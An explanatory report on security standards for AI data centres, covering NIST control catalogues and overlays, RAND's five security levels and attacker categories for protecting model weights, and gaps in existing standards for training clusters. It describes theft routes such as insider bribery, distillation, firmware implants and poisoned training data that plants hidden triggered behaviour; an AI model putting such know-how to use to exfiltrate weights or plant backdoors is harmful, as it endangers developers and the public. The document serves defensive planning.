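# Security standards for AI infrastructure: what they cover and how they are set

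## What is a security standard, and what does an AI data centre hold that needs one?

Security standards for AI infrastructure are written requirements for protecting the data centres, chips, networks, staff and suppliers that companies rely on to train and run AI models. The most valuable thing in such a data centre is usually the file containing a model's weights, because anyone who has it can run the model. Weights are the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. RAND, a US research organisation, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

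As of October 2026, nobody has finished a security standard for the AI data centres that hold these files. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, report "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" specific to AI data centre security. Their report is a draft, numbered SP 800-239, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for public comment from 27 July to 25 September. Even a final version would not fill this gap, because Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats and suggest remedies as groundwork for later guidelines. They cover only the computing environment, and leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort.

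### Standards, guidelines, codes, laws and certificates

People use the word "standard" loosely in this field. In the strict sense, it means a document, agreed by a recognised body, whose requirements are precise enough for someone to check whether an organisation meets them. A guideline recommends good practice and leaves more room for judgment. A code of practice usually accompanies a law. The law states a duty in general terms, such as taking appropriate security measures, and the code describes conduct that a regulator will normally accept as meeting it. A law binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can penalise those who break it. In certification, an outside body examines an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes.

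A standard is binding only when a law, a contract or a government purchasing rule requires people to follow it, so the same text can bind one organisation and not another. Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), for example, US federal agencies and contractors who run systems on their behalf must implement a minimum set of the security measures in NIST's catalogue. A private company that does no such work can choose whether to follow the document. NIST also states that organisations need not use the newer documents in which it adapts its catalogue to AI.

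### One control, from the catalogue to an AI overlay

Most proposals for AI build on that catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. It is made up of controls, each of which is one specific security requirement. Controls are grouped into families, such as access control ("AC"). AC-3 requires an organisation to enforce whatever access permissions it has set. A number in brackets marks an optional strengthening of the control, as in AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization".

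The one-sentence requirement begins "Enforce dual authorization for" and ends in a blank, which each organisation fills with the privileged commands or other actions it chooses. Two authorised people must approve each of these actions before the system carries it out, so one dishonest or compromised employee cannot do it alone. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

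Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes three security baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency rates how much harm would follow if its system lost confidentiality (outsiders read the data), integrity (someone alters the data) or availability (the system stops working), and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. All three baselines include AC-3 but not AC-3(2).

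The omission fits the assumptions behind the baselines. NIST states that they do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time). It adds that organisations facing either will probably need more controls from the catalogue. A developer of leading AI models has to plan for both. It could meet every access-control requirement in the high baseline without requiring a second person to approve a copy of the weights.

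An overlay can close that kind of gap by adapting the catalogue to a particular kind of system. It can add, remove or tighten controls, explain what a control means in that setting, or fill in the catalogue's blanks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after the top level of RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. It takes the form of an overlay partly because high-security organisations already work with the NIST catalogue, and partly because an overlay shows only what differs from their existing practice.

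The entry for AC-3(2) reprints NIST's sentence unchanged and adds further guidance. Under this guidance, organisations should apply dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action, above all to operations on "covered models" and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. Covered models are those a developer has designated as needing this level of protection. For any operation on model weights, at least one of the two approvers must come from the most heavily vetted category of staff. Software should enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. The reason given for the emphasis is that private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries.

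They do not fill in NIST's blank, though, so each organisation still writes its own list of actions. Two developers could both follow the overlay and disagree on whether an engineer needs a second approver to open a saved copy of the weights for debugging. Other entries are more specific. NIST tells organisations to examine certain transfers for "unsanctioned information" but leaves them to define the term. Thiergart and colleagues define it as adversarial content, which includes poisoned training data and inputs meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

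How much protection an overlay gives also depends on the baseline beneath it, so a claim to follow an AI overlay is not very informative unless the reader knows the baseline. The AI proposals start from different baselines. NIST (2026), in the plan for its overlay on predictive AI, assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, but invites alternatives. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, recommends starting from the high-impact baseline. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department level for classified data, and their first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

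### Four zones and a training run

Guo and Tomlinson divide the AI data centre into four zones, a layout they take over from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers.

| Zone | What it contains | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login services, the gateway for requests to AI models, data transfer nodes | Users, administrators and data enter and leave |
| Management | Job schedulers, identity management, monitoring and logging | Operators configure the machines and watch over them |
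| Computing | Servers dense with accelerators, and the fast networks between them | Models train and answer requests |
| Data storage | Local disks, file systems and large object stores | Datasets, checkpoints and finished models rest |

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). The zones are defined by function, so one hall may hold equipment from all four, and one server in a sense belongs to more than one zone. For example, many servers have a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its low-level software from the management zone even when the main operating system is off.

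A training run uses every zone. Raw text, images and video first enter through a data transfer node in the access zone and go into the object store. Servers in the computing zone then convert this data into tokens, the small units a language model processes. An engineer logs in through the access zone and submits the training job, and a scheduler in the management zone assigns it to a set of servers.

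Once the run starts, the accelerators pull in batches of data. The fast memory packaged next to each chip holds the data, the current weights, and the gradients, which are the corrections applied to the weights at each step. No single chip can do the work of a large run, so the accelerators constantly exchange gradients over short links within a rack and a wider network between racks. Some companies spread one run across several sites, so traffic from the run also travels between buildings. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre.

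Hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can set off a cascade that halts a training run that lasts several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which the run can resume, in the storage zone. A run that saved one every hour for two months would leave about 1,440 in storage, each a working or half-trained version of the model, unless someone deleted the old ones.

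The final weights are kept in the same storage zone, but each group of serving machines also loads its own copy into accelerator memory to answer users' requests. The gateway in the access zone passes requests in and answers out. By the time a model is on sale, its weights may exist as a master file, a series of checkpoints, perhaps some backups, and a live copy in each serving group. If an operator fails to clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer on that chip may be able to read what is left.

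### What can go wrong with each asset

The obvious threat to the weights is theft, but an attacker can also alter them in place. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on GPU memory flipped stored values and badly degraded a model's accuracy. An attacker can also take much of a model's value without accessing the weights file, by sending the model large numbers of queries and training a cheaper model to imitate the answers. Protecting the storage zone doesn't prevent this kind of attack, called distillation, so the operator has to catch it at the gateway by logging queries and looking for suspicious patterns.

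Checkpoints carry the same risk as the weights, since one saved late in a run is nearly the finished model. Saving checkpoints often protects availability, because a failure then sets the run back hours instead of weeks, but it also gives a thief more copies to find. If an intruder alters a checkpoint and the run later resumes from it, the change carries over into the model.

In this setting, algorithms are the research findings and software that make training work well. Thiergart and colleagues list them as protected assets because a rival could use them to develop comparable capabilities. Algorithms may be harder to guard than weights because an important training method can fit on a page or in a departing employee's memory. A limit on how much data may leave a building will not stop such a method from leaking.

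Training data is expensive to collect, and some of it falls under privacy law or medical confidentiality, so a leak can harm the people described in it as well as the developer. An attacker can also poison the dataset by slipping in corrupted material, so that the model learns something false or acquires a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input.

The integrity of the training run covers everything else that could make the finished model differ from the one its developers meant to build. Attackers can interfere through software, as in December 2022, when they planted a malicious component named torchtriton among the packages that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, depends on. The cause can also be accidental, since some defective chips pass factory tests and then return wrong results without an error message, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. An operator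 whose model turns out worse than expected may find it hard to tell whether a defective chip or sabotage was the cause.

Availability fails when the service or training run stops. Attackers can send inputs chosen to make a model do unusually heavy computation, block a data feed that training depends on, or attack the power and cooling systems. Loss of availability is the most visible kind of damage and often the easiest to repair.

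These assets often belong to different parties. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights kept safe, and the building's operator wants protection from malicious code that either of the other two might run. A standard that applied only to the operator would leave out other people who can lose or leak the weights.

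### Why nobody can recall a stolen weight file

A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. The weight file contains all of the model's abilities, and a thief can run it on their own machines without contacting the developer. Most stolen credentials, by contrast, can be revoked, because they work only while a system under the owner's control accepts them. A bank can cancel a card number, an administrator can reset a password, and a company that sells access to its model over the internet can close an abuser's account.

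A developer may not know that its model's weights have been stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. The copy is identical, so the thief can copy it again or pass it on. Copying can also be quick. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each (a format Guo and Tomlinson describe as increasingly common), takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes. A court can order someone to delete a copy, but only someone it can identify and reach, and it would struggle to verify that no other copies remained.

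Some developers choose to publish their models' weights, which lets anyone study, modify and run the models, as Guo and Tomlinson note. Modifying a model can include retraining it to remove its safeguards. Someone who steals a model's weights can do all of this without the owner's consent.

The thief's gain is limited because running a large model for many users still takes a great many accelerators, and the file loses commercial value as better models appear. Any dangerous capability, however, stays just as dangerous. Encryption helps if the thief gets the file without the key. But the accelerators have to work on decrypted weights, so a readable copy exists inside the computing zone at some point in every run and every answer. Protection then depends on the hardware and on whoever can give it instructions.

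## Which attackers should a standard assume, and how are levels of protection defined?

The protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. Measures that stop a hobbyist who guesses passwords will hardly slow down an intelligence agency. The common scale of protection comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five categories, lists 38 ways they might steal a model, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category.

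General security frameworks have tended to drop fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND (2024) objects that organisations can then reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. That may be acceptable when a company is risking only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm people who had no say in how the company guarded it.

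The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left out poisoned training data, sabotage and loss of service, so a high level does not guarantee protection against an attacker who wants to damage a model instead of stealing it.

### Five categories of attacker

RAND calls the categories "operational capacities", or OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

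| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
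| OC4: standard state operations | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The categories describe operations, not groups, so one country can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that even the most capable states run only a handful at OC5. The budgets cover only the specific operation, not the attacker's earlier spending on tools. This matters most for states, which build up tools and reuse them. RAND warns that pricing an attack as if every tool had to be developed from scratch makes a state look more constrained than it is.

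OC3 includes both a disgruntled senior researcher, who may have no budget or hacking skill, and a ten-person criminal team. RAND groups them together because defending against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so SL3 has to include both sets of measures.

RAND defines each category by comparison with a given number of people ("roughly less capable than or comparable to"), so better tools can move an attacker into a higher category. If software let one competent hacker do the work of ten, that hacker would count as OC3 even with an OC2 budget. A developer that chose its security level based on which groups might attack it would need to reassess that choice as the tools improved.

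### Thirty-eight ways in

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The vectors range from exploiting outdated software to a military takeover of the building.

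RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, it included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported real cases that were not public. Each vector then received a score from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 5 means more than 80%, and the scores in between rise in steps of 20 percentage points.

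These percentages assume that the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, not a well-defended AI developer. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief doesn't obtain them. Each percentage is for a single operation by the most capable attacker in the category. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

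Here are the scores for three of the vectors:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

For bribery, an amateur with $1,000 and a lone professional with $10,000 both score 1, presumably because neither has the money or time to find and win over the right employee. A crime syndicate scores 4, the same as a standard state operation, and a top-priority state operation scores 5.

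RAND places each defence against a given vector in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For bribery that level is SL3, where RAND adds an insider-threat programme and asks for several people to approve sensitive actions, the kind of rule that NIST's high baseline leaves out. At SL4 the company also tests its employees' integrity from time to time, and at SL5 nobody enters the data centre unsupervised. A developer at SL2 can still lose its weights to one bribed engineer even if its network is well run, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

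The rule requires no defence against an attack that scores 1, even though such an attack can have up to a one-in-five chance of success. Candidate placement scores 1 for OC3, so a developer aiming for SL3 could follow the rule and ignore the chance that a crime syndicate gets someone hired, even though a patient syndicate might try several times.

RAND did not apply the rule mechanically either. Extra copies of the weights score 2 even for amateurs, which points to SL1, but the measure that regulates and monitors those copies across the company's network appears only at SL2. SL1 requires only that the company keep sensitive data internal. RAND says the benchmarks came from repeated consultation with experts and were informed by the scores but not calculated from them.

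### The five levels

Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. It also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for stopping that attacker. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What a system at this level should do | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive assets; basic security training for new staff |
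| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; encryption keys in a management system; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates or insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; approval by several people; attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard state operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing; vetting of investors |
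| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority state operations | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented information |

SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. RAND thinks a company at SL1 is better off buying standard security products than building its own, because home-made ones tend to introduce new flaws. At SL2 the main tasks are to eliminate blind spots and to move the copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems.

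From SL3 upward, the designer has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a colleague's login or a software flaw unknown to the vendor. RAND therefore recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

At SL4 the developer stops trusting software at the most critical points and puts the protection into hardware. One example is confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. This helps protect model weights, which must be decrypted before accelerators can use them. Another example is a physical cap on how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte weight file would take about three months to send over a link capped at one megabit per second. Text answers are much smaller, so in principle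 a model could still serve some users through such a link.

RAND defines its highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 sites for running finished models and argued that proven technology was enough to build them.

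### How far to trust the estimates

The scores and benchmarks rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND asked the experts for scores, circulated draft estimates for comment, and then held workshops where they could debate in person. It rejected claims that documented attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a vector was infeasible for a group known to have used it.

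Expert judgment was probably the only way RAND could estimate its 190 probabilities. It could point to one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, which is too few to support those estimates. Records of attacks on other systems help, but they miss the most skilled attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of published cases would therefore make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are.

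Outsiders cannot check testimony about secret operations, and the scores are less systematic than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average, so it has no margin of error.

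The experts' level of agreement is probably a better guide to reliability than their scores. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3, and much less about physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. On the benchmarks, they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over a few measures at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money if the first group is right, and the money buys little protection against the OC5 attackers that SL5 is meant to stop if the second group is right.

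Experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on the rate of output. They found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which ones contribute most to security. As a result, nobody can tell a company that has adopted 80% of a list whether the remaining 20% is trivial or essential.

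The scores also go out of date. They describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, plus social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking. A standard that copied the scores into its requirements would need a way to revise them.

### From a benchmark to 262 controls

RAND called its 2024 benchmarks neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In that version, SL3 added about 40 short entries to those from SL1 and SL2, some as brief as "insider threat program". An engineer could not tell from an entry that brief what to build, and two inspectors could disagree about whether a company had met it.

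RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a much more detailed version. It contains 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, aimed at 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the set so that a developer could adopt it step by step in six to 12 months, whereas it expected some SL5 measures to take years.

Bribery is the clearest example of how an assumed attacker leads to a control. Under the 2024 scores, bribery is a realistic option for a crime syndicate, so SL3 needs defences against it. One defence is to require approval by more than one person, and NIST's catalogue already has wording for this in AC-3(2). If the standard uses that wording, the developer has a text to implement and an assessor can check against it.

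Applying the 2024 rule to the original 38 vectors leaves 29 or 30 for SL3 to address, not the 31 on the new list. The range arises because nine vectors score 1 for OC3, but RAND's text counts eight as feasible only for states. RAND must have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off in the meantime. The difference is small, but it shows that what SL3 covers can change between documents, so a company that claims the level should say which version it means.

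### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

In 2024 RAND set aside model architecture, the structure of a model before training, partly because it is much smaller than the weights and many more people need to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It expresses the value of these insights in computing power: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a few years of such progress could do much more with the chips it already had.

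A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experiment records and researchers' memories. Some can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. People may also accidentally give ideas away in a conference talk or over dinner, in which case an attacker doesn't need to break in.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five categories of attacker. Their experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every attacker, including the weakest category, OC1, but in the 2024 scores for attacks on model weights, bribery was out of reach for the two weakest categories. The comparison is loose, since careless talk and bribery are different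 vectors, but it suggests that a company protecting its ideas needs to address staff habits from the lowest security level rather than waiting until the third.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that each person sees only the information their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to normal business practice. At ISL3 the company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and runs an insider-risk programme. ISL4 and ISL5 can require isolated buildings with shielding against leaked electromagnetic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Because researchers rely heavily on talking to each other, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a greater loss of productivity than from protecting model weights. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

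Insight levels build on the weight levels, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A developer can still choose different levels for the two. For example, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. The framework describes what protecting a given insight against a given attacker would probably take, but the developer decides which insights deserve that protection.

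### Can anyone verify that a developer has met a level?

A developer that says it has reached SL4 is claiming, by RAND's definition, that its system would probably defeat most operations by 100 skilled people with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state. Nobody can measure this directly. RAND's benchmarks call for outside teams to test the system by attacking it, but a commercial team lacks a state's legal cover, intercepted communications and stock of secret software flaws. A successful test attack would cast doubt on the claim, but a failed one would not show that the system could withstand a state-backed attack.

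A clean record is also weak evidence because, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. RAND doesn't give a number for "likely" either, so even knowing the exact odds would not settle whether the developer had passed. It concedes that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and "even controversial".

An assessor cannot observe whether an attack by a syndicate would fail, so it is best to check the security measures instead. For example, an assessor can observe whether the system blocks copying of weights without a second approval, or whether a login works without a hardware key. The 262 controls for SL3 are useful in practice because they give assessors measures to check. Some entries in the 2024 benchmarks would be much harder to inspect, such as the SL4 requirement that the security team be empowered not to compromise when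 other parts of the company object.

A list of controls is more useful for identifying inadequate security than for proving that security is adequate. RAND makes a similar point about its benchmarks, which help to distinguish an organisation whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect from one that reaches the same goal by a different route. Passing is less informative because the conclusion that the controls would stop a particular attacker still depends on the experts' estimates, which are least certain at SL4 and SL5. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. A company could pass on every listed control and still lose its model weights through a forgotten copy that the assessor never knew to look for. Security teams may also start working to satisfy the checklist, and RAND recognises that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from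 an organisation's own weak points.

An outsider can disprove a company's claim that "we have implemented these 262 controls", but mostly can't disprove "we can stop a crime syndicate". A regulator or customer would do better to ask for the first claim and treat the level's name as a description of the controls' purpose. Someone outside the company then has to check the claim. Other industries have arrangements for this, and RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regimes enforce their security standards. For AI, the capacity may not exist yet. Geller (2026), in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*, reports on a survey of national security practitioners that found the government unable to verify what developers tell it.

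## Which existing standards apply to AI data centres, and what do they miss?

Operators of AI data centres follow several general security standards, often because their customers require it. Coalfire, a firm that sells security assessments, lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 among the contract requirements that suppliers to leading AI companies should expect. These standards were not written with AI training in mind, so an operator can comply with them and still leave model weights exposed.

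### What the general standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation has to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and keep reviewing the results. Companies in many industries use it to reassure customers and business partners.

SOC 2 is a report on a service provider's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. Cloud and software companies commonly show these reports to prospective customers.

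The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 lists desirable outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Any organisation can use it to find weak spots and set priorities. It doesn't prescribe specific measures, so NIST suggests using a framework like this to find where safeguards are needed, then choosing them from SP 800-53.

Most of the AI proposals draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls grouped into 20 families. Federal agencies use it, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that procurement rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement it.

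SP 800-171 is a shorter set of requirements for companies and universities that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. Its main users are defence contractors. The Defense Department checks many of them through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Providers must meet requirements from SP 800-53, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's equivalent for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret.

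Data centre designers and owners use TIA-942, a standard for the building published by the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA). The current version covers power, cooling, telecommunications, fire protection, physical security and surveillance, according to TIA's article *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*.

| Standard | What it covers | Kind of assessment | How it applies to model weights |
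|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The parts of an organisation that it chooses to include | Certification by an accredited outside body | As one information asset among many, if the organisation lists them |
| SOC 2 | A service and its supporting systems, as the provider describes them | Report by an independent accounting firm | Only if the description includes the systems that hold them |
| CSF 2.0 | An organisation's whole security programme | Usually self-assessment | Through general outcomes for protecting data |
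| SP 800-53 | Federal systems, and others by choice or contract | Assessment by the organisation or an outsider | Through general controls |
| SP 800-171 | Non-federal systems with controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment or outside assessment, depending on the contract | Only if they count as such information |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for federal agencies | Usually an independent test, then government authorisation | Only if they sit inside the authorised service |
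| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services for data up to Secret | Defense Department authorisation | Only if they sit inside the authorised service |
| TIA-942 | Data centre buildings and their equipment | Optional outside certification | Only through the building's physical security |

None of these standards has specific rules for model weights. Companies also choose which systems to certify, so a developer could obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its customer service systems and leave out the training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* therefore tells auditors to confirm that outside assessments include the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

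Complying with one standard doesn't prove compliance with another. NIST publishes a table matching its controls to those in ISO/IEC 27001, but it warns readers on the page for *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) not to assume that matched entries are equivalent.

### Two searches for the gaps

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published its gap analysis of widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the three NIST documents above, in February 2026. It examined where each standard's assumptions about system layout, enforcement and visibility stop holding in an AI training cluster.

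The foundation considered only sites where one company owns everything, shares the space with no one, and trains leading models. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves out sites used to answer users' requests and buildings that several companies share. The second omission is fairly large, since Lawfare reports that shared buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres worldwide, although they hold only about a fifth of global computing capacity.

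In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson instead compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had a security overlay. That overlay, the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53 and builds on the moderate baseline. The differences they found in AI data centres include a public gateway for AI requests, more varied users, denser accelerators and much more data moving in and out.

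They list 14 threats and challenges. Some, such as dishonest insiders and floods of requests that overload a service, are familiar in any data centre, so an entry on the list doesn't mean that existing standards lack a control for it. The foundation's six gaps, by contrast, are places where it found the standards inadequate.

| Issue | Foundation for American Innovation | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|
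| Traffic between accelerators | Gap: inspection loses much of its usefulness | Challenge: speed and scale make monitoring hard |
| Management plane | Gap | Threat |
| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | Gap | Threat |
| Detection and response | Gap in both | Mainly a challenge for monitoring and audits |
| Checkpoints | Gap: each is a portable copy of the model | A means of recovering from failures |
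| Emanations (stray electronic signals) | Gap | Building security is out of scope |
| Hardware shared between customers | Out of scope | Threat |
| Silent data corruption | Not one of the six gaps | Threat |
| Training across several sites | Not one of the six gaps | Threat |

### Why a firewall cannot inspect the training network

Suppose an intruder controls one server in a training cluster and wants to read the weights in another server's memory. In an ordinary company network, a firewall might sit between the two machines and block messages that break its rules. SP 800-53 assumes this kind of arrangement. Its control SC-7, which is in all three baselines, requires organisations to monitor and control traffic at a system's outer boundary and at key points inside it.

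Traffic from outside an AI data centre arrives at a router at the outer boundary, and the operator decrypts it before sending it on to the internal network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a monitoring device between the decryption step and the internal network, where it can read everything that passes.

Data inside the cluster travels over other networks. Oracle, which rents out such clusters, distinguishes three: a front-end network that connects to storage and sometimes the internet, a back-end network that links the servers, and a third that connects the accelerators to each other.

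The back-end network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system. Firewalls and intrusion detectors usually depend on the operating system for access to traffic, so they can inspect very little of this exchange (scthornton, 2024, *Securing High-Speed AI Networks*). On the third network, accelerators read and write each other's memory almost as if it were their own.

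The operator could try to put inspection devices on the cables instead. TIA gives typical speeds of 10 to 40 gigabits per second for older data centres and at least 100 for the connections in AI clusters. A cluster with 10,000 links running at 100 gigabits per second would need 25,000 devices that each inspect 40 gigabits per second. Accelerators also wait for each other's gradients, so if inspection delays one link, it can slow the whole training run.

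Faster devices would not entirely solve the problem, because weights and gradients constantly cross this network during normal training, and the intruder's copy would look much like that traffic.

Network hardware between accelerators can enforce permissions, so the foundation's claim that inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist" there is a little too strong about enforcement. NVIDIA, which makes much of this equipment, describes a check in which the hardware compares the key in each memory request with the expected key and discards the request if they don't match. The check doesn't detect whether a permitted transfer is suspicious, so an intruder who takes over a server with valid keys can still use them.

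Guo and Tomlinson also consider firewalls inadequate, but mainly because they do little against insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. They recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and request, even inside the network. They don't explain how an operator would apply this to billions of direct memory operations without slowing down training.

Controls at the outer boundary remain useful because a thief who copies the weights inside the cluster still has to get them out. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators at some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through the gateways. Sabotage is easier than theft because an attacker can corrupt the gradients on one server without sending anything outside.

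Training across several sites also weakens the boundary, because an attacker may be able to intercept or alter gradients sent between sites. Guo and Tomlinson list this as a separate threat.

### Control from beneath the operating system

The two analyses agree most closely on the management plane, the separate network and processors that operators use to start, configure and update servers. An attacker who controls it could use the servers' baseboard management controllers to install malicious firmware (the low-level software built into a device) across the whole cluster. The foundation therefore recommends giving the management plane the highest level of protection and isolating its network.

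*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and built nine working attacks.

Attackers can also hide malicious code in firmware. Malicious code in the firmware that starts a server can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, a new hard drive and a factory reset, according to Guo and Tomlinson. An operator who wipes a compromised server and returns it to the cluster may therefore leave the malicious code in place. Network cards, accelerators and storage controllers have their own firmware, so an attacker can hide code in several places on one server.

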